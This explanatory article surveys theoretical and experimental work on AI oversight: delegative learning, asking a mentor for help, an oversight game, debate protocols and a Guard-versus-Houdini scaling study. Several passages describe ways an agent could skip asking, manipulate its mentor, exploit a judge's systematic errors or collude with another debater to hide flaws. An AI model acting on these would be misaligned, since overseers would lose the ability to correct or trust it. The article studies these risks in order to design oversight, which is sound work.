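In the first post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor knows the environment and the reward. The agent delegates when the loss it expects from acting alone exceeds a threshold. A comment on the post explains how to choose the threshold for an agent that plans over t rounds. If the threshold is proportional to t^(−1/x), the agent loses about t^(1−1/x) in total by acting alone. It also delegates up to about t^(2/x) times, and loses something each time because the mentor isn't perfect. The two losses balance at x = 3, which gives about t^(2/3) delegations, or 10,000 in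 a million rounds. The total loss disappears only if the mentor's choices keep improving as t increases, which is a strong requirement.

The second post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent see the reward and asks much less of the mentor. In the 2019 version, the mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- They never take an action that reduces the best long-run value still achievable.
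- They take an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some number ε.

A mediocre mentor can meet both conditions. If ten routes are all safe but only one is fast, a mentor who picks among them at random meets them for any ε below 10%. An agent that always delegated would do no better than this mentor. The agent instead learns which actions are safe from the mentor and which of those are good from the reward, so it can end up performing better than the mentor.

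The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The agent updates the probabilities of these hypotheses as it observes more. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the mentor.

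In the example with A and B, the mentor always takes A under one hypothesis and B under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. When the mentor picks A, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis and never has to ask again.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations using the information each one provides. The agent starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty about which of N hypotheses is true. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η, and each delegation then provides, on average, at least on the order of ηε bits. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order log N/(ηε). For 16 hypotheses, η = 0.1% and ε = 10%, this bound is 40,000, ignoring constant factors. The agent in the A and B example needed only one delegation because the mentor's choice provided a full bit.

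The agent might drop the true hypothesis and then walk into a trap. The probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or 1.5% in the example. Halving η halves this bound but doubles the limit on delegations.

Kosoy's final theorem discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so roughly the next H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. With a suitable cutoff, the average loss per round is of order H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead thus needs only ten times as many delegations and loses a tenth as much per round.

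The constants are very large, though. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 10%, the bound on the average loss falls below 1 only when H exceeds about 10¹⁴ rounds, even if a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is no larger than 1. The loss can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for shorter horizons. It also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, but an agent that reads emails may never see the same situation twice.

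### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. In each round, the agent receives an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A payoff of 99.9% in every round gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. This total, rather than the average per round, should approach zero.

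The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. It applies them to new inputs by assuming local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x instead changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For instance, if the mentor would approve a payment of $100, approving one of $101 to the same supplier is probably almost as safe.

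This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so in some cases the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000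 wrong guesses the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. A finite VC dimension, the measure of richness introduced earlier, is enough as long as the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, Plaut and colleagues instead require a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force a learner to make. For example, rules that block an action above a certain risk score have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing scores in the range where the learner is still unsure.

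A fairly simple algorithm works under either condition. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, picks one at random according to the weights and usually follows it. In a random sample of rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input where it asked and the mentor chose that action.

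The limit on policies keeps mistakes rare, and the rule about distance limits the risk each one adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying these gives the theorem's limit on regret, T^(−1/(2n+1)). The agent asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of at most 1%, and asks about 100,000 questions.

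Local generalization is still necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible to guarantee even for policy classes with finite VC dimension.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and the theorem compares agent and mentor on the same inputs. In practice, an agent must also do useful work, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left this case open. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues solved it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026).

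Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and act separately for T rounds. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives 1 point per round forever and the agent's leads to a state that gives 0 forever, the regret is T − 1. The agent never returns to the starting state, and the number of possible states may be infinite.

The proof builds the method in stages, starting with a learner that hears the mentor's answer after every round. If the mentor's policy is in a class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d mistakes, however many rounds there are. If the mentor instead answers in only k of the T rounds on average, chosen at random, and the learner updates only on those, the bound on its expected number of mistakes rises to dT/k. With d = 10 and answers in 1% of rounds, that bound is 1,000.

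The next stage adds the rule about unfamiliar inputs, under which the agent asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than a distance r away. Each remaining mistake then adds a risk of at most Lr, so the total risk is at most LrdT/k. The rule also adds questions, roughly in proportion to 1/rⁿ, because it takes about that many regions of width r to fill an n-dimensional space.

The last stage turns a limit on risk into a limit on lost reward without changing the algorithm. Here local generalization applies to the next state, so a mistake can shift that state's probabilities only slightly. At worst, a shift makes the agent lose all its later rewards, which are at most 1 per round. If the total risk is at most R, the lost reward is therefore at most (T + 1)R. This step requires the limit R to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, which it does because the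 agent never sees the payoffs and so behaves the same way under all of them.

With the best choices of k and r, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows, up to constant factors, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | In a million rounds | In a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
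| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

In the one-dimensional case, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in the first million rounds. A reviewer who answers 60 an hour would need about 530 hours to answer them. In the ten-dimensional case, it would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds for the share of rounds in which the agent asks to fall to 1%. In both cases this share falls over time, but the total number of questions grows without limit, so no fixed number of answers is enough.

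These figures come from an upper bound, and a better method might need far fewer questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe their results as only barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start, so that its questions don't have to cover the whole space. A language model's training might serve this purpose, though nobody has proved a bound for that case.

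The algorithm also needs to measure perfectly how far a new state is from earlier ones, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. If the agent mistakes a new kind of attack for a familiar situation, it won't ask the mentor about it.

### How much depends on the mentor

The theorems of Plaut and both groups of colleagues assume a mentor with a fixed policy. If the policy kept changing unpredictably, the agent could never stop asking questions. Human reviewers may not have a fixed policy even when their aims stay the same. For example, a reviewer who rejects a payment in the morning and approves an identical one when tired in the afternoon is not following any single rule that the agent could learn.

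The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with a regret of 1% has a 59% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists.

A capable agent makes this requirement harder to meet. It asks about unfamiliar situations, which may be the ones the mentor understands least. Suppose a research agent designs a molecule unlike any that chemists have studied and asks whether to produce it. If the mentor mistakenly says yes, the agent produces it and treats similar molecules as safe. Even if the result is a disaster, the agent's regret is zero because the mentor would have done the same.

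An agent that mostly imitates its mentor may rarely get into situations that only a more capable agent could reach. But the theorem guarantees only that such an agent will perform about as well as the mentor, which is a serious limitation if people want it to do things they can't do themselves. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, but the mentor must recognise every trap, including those in states the mentor would probably never have reached alone. Kosoy concedes in the second post that this is unrealistic for humans. The assumption also makes the model unsuitable for studying AI meant to prevent catastrophes, since the mentor could already prevent them all.

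The first post deals with a mentor who has beliefs about the environment but doesn't know it for certain. If those beliefs are well calibrated, the agent approaches the best performance possible for someone who holds them, but it can't be guaranteed to do better. An action may be a trap in one possible world and necessary for success in another. If nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand and the mentor doesn't know which is real, asking the mentor can't help.

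The agent might also influence the mentor. The same post allows for "corrupt" states, in which someone has sabotaged the communication channel or the agent has manipulated the mentor. The guarantee still holds if the agent can avoid these states for a long time without giving up much value, and if the mentor is extremely averse to entering them. This also assumes that the agent has no hidden reason to seek them out.

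### An agent with its own incentives

All these theorems assume that the agent follows the stated algorithm, including its rule for when to ask for help. An agent that pursues its own reward might prefer not to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study when such an agent's preference for acting alone is compatible with what the human wants.

They start with an AI system whose behaviour is fixed and add two choices at each step. The agent decides whether to carry out the system's proposed action ("play") or defer to the human ("ask"). At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

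Their main theorem concerns a switch from asking to playing in one state, with everything else unchanged. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. The theorem needs two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which any change in a player's expected total reward that results from that player's own choices equals the change in a shared quantity Φ, the potential. The values of the agent and the human can then be written as

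V_agent = Φ + U_agent and V_human = Φ + U_human,

where U_agent depends only on the human's policy and U_human only on the agent's. The second condition, the "ask-burden assumption", is that U_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

Because the human's policy stays the same, U_agent does too, so any gain for the agent must be a gain in Φ. The human receives the same gain in Φ, and U_human doesn't fall, so the human can't end up worse off.

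The conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the change in U_human equals the human's gain minus the agent's gain. The ask-burden assumption therefore means the human gains at least as much as the agent from every such switch. If the agent would gain 3 by acting alone and the human would lose 10, U_human would fall by 13, and the theorem would not apply. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to build into the system, and on this reading the hard part is ensuring that a real agent satisfies them.

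They also prove weaker results for when the conditions hold only approximately. If the agent's value and the human's never differ by more than δ, and the agent gains more than 2δ by playing, the human gains too. If each player has a shared reward plus a private one of at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01, this limit is 4 for γ = 0.99 and 40 for γ = 0.999, so even a small conflict of interest can matter when the agent plans far ahead.

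The simplest way to meet the conditions exactly is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The designer then needs a list of the unsafe actions in every state. If some pair of policies avoids them all, Overman and Bayati prove that the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can lower the penalty alone without giving up safety. The theorem doesn't establish how large that penalty is or how it changes with the agent's capability.

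Unsafe outcomes can be stable as well. Take a single state in which the proposed action is unsafe, with a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both players receive the following reward:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking only lowers the payoff if the human always trusts, and so does overseeing if the agent always plays. Neither player can therefore improve on −50 by acting alone, and a larger penalty would not change this. However, if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, the agent does better by asking, so a little experimentation during training can lead both players to the safe outcome.

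This happened in Overman and Bayati's experiments. In a small simulated world with lava across the usual route, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end each player intervened in about 28% of steps. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. But both models received the same reward, and the experiment was designed so that overseeing a risky step always prevented harm, so it did not test human reviewers or an agent with conflicting interests.

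Overman and Bayati analyse one game in which the human's and the agent's rewards differ. The human can correct the system only by shutting it down, and being asked reduces the human's reward. For the ask-burden assumption to hold, they require that letting the proposed action go ahead is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes actions that benefit the agent but harm the human, which are the ones an overseer would most want to stop.

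In the table above, suppose the agent also receives a private reward of 60 whenever the unsafe action goes ahead. Playing is now worth about 10 to the agent, while asking a human who oversees is worth −0.2, so the agent plays. The human can't prevent this by overseeing more often, because they can intervene only when the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. An overseer who can't count on voluntary deference needs a way to check and stop the agent without being asked.

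## Debate and the number of judgments a human must make

An overseer who has no time to redo an agent's work can ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this called debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. Training rewards each system only for winning, which gives it an incentive to point out any mistake it finds in its opponent's argument. If the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small step, the judge has to check only that step, however long the argument is.

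### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose eight invoices are for $40, $25, $60, $15, $30, $50, $20 and $10, which total $250. One system, the proposer, claims the total is $240, and the other, the critic, disputes this. In each round, the proposer states the running total at the midpoint of the disputed invoices, and the critic says which half contains the mistake.

| Invoices in dispute | Change in running total, according to the proposer | Midpoint stated by the proposer | Half the critic challenges |
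|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | From $0 to $240 | $140 after invoice 4 | Second |
| 5 to 8 | From $140 to $240 | $210 after invoice 6 | First |
| 5 to 6 | From $140 to $210 | $170 after invoice 5 | Second |

Only invoice 6 is left. The proposer says it raised the total from $170 to $210, but the judge looks at the invoice, sees $50 and decides for the critic.

An honest critic would also have caught a different lie. The running total starts at a correct value and ends at a false one, so whatever midpoint the proposer states, at least one half also starts at a correct value and ends at a false one. The critic picks that half. If the proposer's total and midpoints are all correct, the critic has no faulty step to find. Three rounds are enough for eight invoices, ten for 1,024 and 30 for about a billion, and the judge checks only one addition in each case.

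### How many bits the judge must inspect

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve when its memory is limited in this way, however many steps it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. A program can stay within the memory limit by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing its memory, but the number of lines grows exponentially with the size of the board. PSPACE includes all of P, and most researchers think it also contains much harder problems, though nobody has proved this.

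A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats itself, but two debaters who disagree about the run can narrow their dispute to a single step in 100 rounds by halving the disputed portion each time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this method to show that debates of manageable length can settle every problem in PSPACE, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

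*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read by its debate query complexity. Let f be a known function that gives a yes/no answer for every input of n bits. The debaters take turns writing bits, and the judge follows a fixed rule for choosing which bits of the input or the debate to inspect. Each choice may depend on the bits already inspected. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits the judge can inspect in a debate designed so that the debater with the right answer can always win. Unread bits don't count, so the debate itself may be very long.

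To get an upper bound, suppose a circuit of s gates computes f, where each gate combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. If the final answer is false, at least one such gate exists. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then its output and two inputs, so log₂ s + 3 bits are enough.

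The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a table of limited size that may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. To show that so few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a longer debate that the judge would have to read in full. They then have the proposer also write out the judge's calculation, so that the critic can dispute a single gate of it. For the converse, they note that a judge who inspects c log₂ n bits can see at most nᶜ different sequences, so a table of limited size can describe everything the judge might do.

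The lower bound applies to any f that depends on all n bits of its input. A judge who inspects ℓ bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, can follow different paths, but all the paths together include at most 2ˡ − 1 different bits. If some input bit is on none of them, changing that bit can change the right answer but not the verdict. So 2ˡ − 1 must be at least n, and ℓ must exceed log₂ n. Choosing bits at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs log₂ n − 3. For an input of a billion bits, the bounds are as follows:

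| Bound | Bits the judge inspects |
|---|---|
| Minimum, if the answer depends on the whole input | 30 |
| Enough for a circuit with eight gates per input bit | 36 |
| Enough for a circuit with n² gates | 63 |
| Enough for a circuit with n³ gates | 93 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum for an input of a million bits at only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Their upper bound is higher for problems that need larger circuits.

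Proving that a particular problem in P needs much more than the minimum would be very hard. If a problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, then by the upper bound log₂ s must be at least log₂ n + 3, so every circuit for the problem has at least 8n gates. But the best lower bound proved for an explicitly described problem of this kind is about 5n gates. A proof that some problem in P needs log₂ n + 6 bits would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit theory. Many problems may still need more than the minimum.

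Thirty bits is far fewer than the 4,800 in a 100-word summary, but most of the 30 only specify where the judge should look, and the theorem assumes that the judgment itself is as easy as checking one logic gate. A lawyer might need a day to decide whether a clause treats a tenant fairly, even though the answer is also one bit. No known function f defines fairness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the number of queries.

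### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic in the invoice example could add up the numbers, but in harder cases a critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose a very large number x is the product of two secret primes and the proposer claims that x is prime. The proposer splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime. But to pick a false claim in every round, the critic would have to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

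One solution is to make the proposer write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. In the example with x, the proposer would have to list far too many numbers, so it could not make the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the human judge must answer stays constant as the argument gets longer. People judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objects.

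This solution excludes problems whose full argument is too long to write down, and it assumes the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. Human judgments also vary, so a debater predicts the share of raters who would make a given judgment. Suppose the proposer predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study, and so leaves it out of a review of caffeine research. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

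The number of answers needed grows as K², where K limits how strongly small shifts in the raters' judgments can affect the final result. If the probability of a yes shifts by at most 1% on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K%. The number of answers doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but even for K = 1 the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

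Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute to one subclaim, but the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and so on until a person judges the last one. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to these errors, so it gets almost no reward for obfuscation.

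An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim in the argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, then ρ = 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion worthless. If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safe but deprives people of a correct answer.

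The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. This term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The theorem also guarantees honest results only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. An earlier version of the work defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

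### The price of a fragile argument

The researchers who made this correction then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the proposer states whether each subclaim is true, and the critic may reject an argument that depends too much on individual subclaims. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random for the next round and does not need to know whether it is false.

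The critic first gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. The critic then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the wrongly answered subclaims would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

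Suppose people accept a claim if at least 50 of 99 research papers are sound and support it. The proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or not support it, so a paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of these at least 26% of the time, and ρ is about 3.9. If the soundness of each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 observations, the debate has three levels. When the claim is false, the debate ends at a false observation with probability at least 1/ρ³. The table shows how many debates give a 99% chance of catching a false claim, if the margin is the same at every level. Each debate ends with one human judgment.

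| Items said to support the claim, out of 99 | Sensitivity ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 270 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 3,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 576,000 |

Checking every observation would take about 970,000 judgments. Debate avoids nearly all of them when the evidence is clear, but far fewer when a single item could change the conclusion.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, any procedure that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. For 66 items out of 99 and 99% reliability, the bound is 57 judgments. Their protocol is "instance-optimal" because this bound applies to each argument, not just the hardest one, and the number of judgments the protocol uses exceeds it only by a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that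 the only way to learn what a person would say about a question is to ask that person.

The bound counts the critic's own predictions of human judgments together with the judge's answers, so it is not quite a minimum for human work. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment here if the debaters work through all 970,000 observations. The new protocol avoids that work by using more human judgments. It also improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does.

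### Learning what convinces the judge

All these protocols assume that the debaters know or can predict what the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) instead treat the judge's rule as something the debaters must learn. The researchers doubt that AI systems will ever solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and expect the systems' advantage over people to come from facts the systems have learned.

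In each round of Lechner and colleagues' model, the proposer predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question, both debaters present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only that the judge's rule belongs to a certain class, and they never see the right answer. Under the judge's rule, some argument for the right answer is strong enough to beat every objection, but a weak argument can lead to a wrong verdict. If the debaters cooperate and don't act randomly, the lowest limit they can guarantee on the number of mistakes equals a quantity called the debate learning dimension.

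The number of mistakes can depend heavily on how the critic behaves. In one of the paper's examples, the same yes/no question comes up in every round, and the proposer can use either a strong argument, which always leads the judge to the right answer, or a weak one, which leads the judge to accept whatever the critic says. The proposer tries combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps the first one that wins. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, there is a 25% chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and uses them in every later round. That makes at least 250 mistakes in 1,000 rounds on average, compared with at most 1.5 if the critic always disagrees.

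Both critics are equally good if judged only by how often they could lose in the worst case, since neither can beat the strong argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the losses the critic could have avoided. But they construct another example in which, even by this measure, opposed debaters may be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

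Wrong verdicts in debate do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary learning. With k wrong labels, an ordinary learner can keep its mistakes to about k, plus terms that grow more slowly. With k wrong verdicts, a debate learner can make on the order of kd mistakes, where d is the debate learning dimension, and one method makes at most 16kd on average. For d = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, this limit is 3,200 mistakes. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, the limit grows by 3.2 mistakes per round, so it guarantees nothing.

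### An experiment with human judges

People who judge debates are wrong far more often than that, at least on unfamiliar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned statement. The researchers also had other AI models judge the debates.

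| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Debate helped people answer more accurately, but it may account for only part of the 16-percentage-point rise in accuracy. The debate group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen somewhat even if people had simply guessed again. When participants answered a related question instead of the one debated, 58% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. People's confidence was a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. Among people who had read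 debates, 61% of all answers were correct, but accuracy was 75% for answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 28% of the total.

Discussion among the judges added little. Human groups were no more accurate after deliberating than before. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. In mixed-model panels of seven, though, deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

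The experiment tested whether arguments persuade people of the truth, not whether the query bounds hold in practice. The judges read the whole exchange, which ran up to 600 words, or about 29,000 bits, and nothing forced the debaters to narrow their dispute to one checkable step. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks required no long chains of reasoning and that no outside experts had checked the statements.

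### Mistaken judges and colluding debaters

Asking several judges and taking the majority makes random mistakes much less likely to produce a wrong verdict, but systematic mistakes remain a problem because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards them. Suppose the judge always misreads $50 on a handwritten invoice as $40. The proposer's step from $170 to $210 then looks correct, and the proposer wins with a false total of $240. Even if the judge misjudges only one in a million kinds of step, a proposer who knows which kind can put the lie there every time.

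Brown-Cohen and colleagues, writing on doubly-efficient debate, leave open whether any protocol can cope with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions. Carro and colleagues cite research on this weakness, called judge hacking, in which Voudouris and others propose diverse juries as a remedy. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, because enlarging a jury whose members all misread handwritten fives makes it no harder to deceive.

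Collusion between the debaters removes the guarantee. The theorems on query complexity and on obfuscation assume that one debater gains what the other loses. But two copies of the same model might share a goal that outweighs winning, and then the critic could leave a real flaw unchallenged or challenge a correct step. If the critic had challenged invoice 1 in the example, the judge would have found nothing wrong and accepted $240. If one step in a billion is false, a judge who checks 30 steps at random has a 3 in 100 million chance of finding it, and would have to check half a billion steps for an even chance. Debate therefore needs few judgments only if the critic is able to expose the flaw and does so.

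An overseer could plant errors in some arguments to test whether the critic reports them, though a capable critic might recognise the planted ones. The overseer could also do without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes methods from cryptography and complexity theory, in which a single system proves its answer to a sceptical checker, and extends them to calculations that include human judgments. This removes the risk of collusion between debaters but requires other assumptions. According to Li and colleagues, the method works if the result would stay the same despite errors in a small share of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgments seem unlikely to follow such a pattern, so in practice the method probably also requires arguments that don't depend on a few details.

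## What changes as the capability gap grows

Most of the theorems so far contain no variable for capability. They depend on quantities such as the growth rate of deviations, and nobody has shown how these change as AI systems improve. An overseer with enough bandwidth for today's system therefore can't calculate how much it will need for the next one. One group of researchers has instead measured how often oversight succeeds when the overseer and the system differ in ability. Others argue that no procedure could reliably check a sufficiently capable system.

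### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to evade it. AI models play both roles. The researchers rate the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

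P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard who is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%. These odds depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them.

Each model has a general rating and, for each game, one rating as Guard and one as Houdini. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. To get the game ratings, Engels and colleagues had the models play one another and chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely.

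They expect a game rating E to depend on the general rating g in three phases:

- Below a threshold g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and E stays at a low value E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, E rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁).
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and E stays at a high value E₂.

With α = 0.5, for example, a 200-point increase in general rating adds 100 points to the rating in the game. Engels and colleagues first tested this shape on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, so more intelligence doesn't help. The ratings showed both plateaus and the slope between them, though some of the weaker models deviated from this shape.

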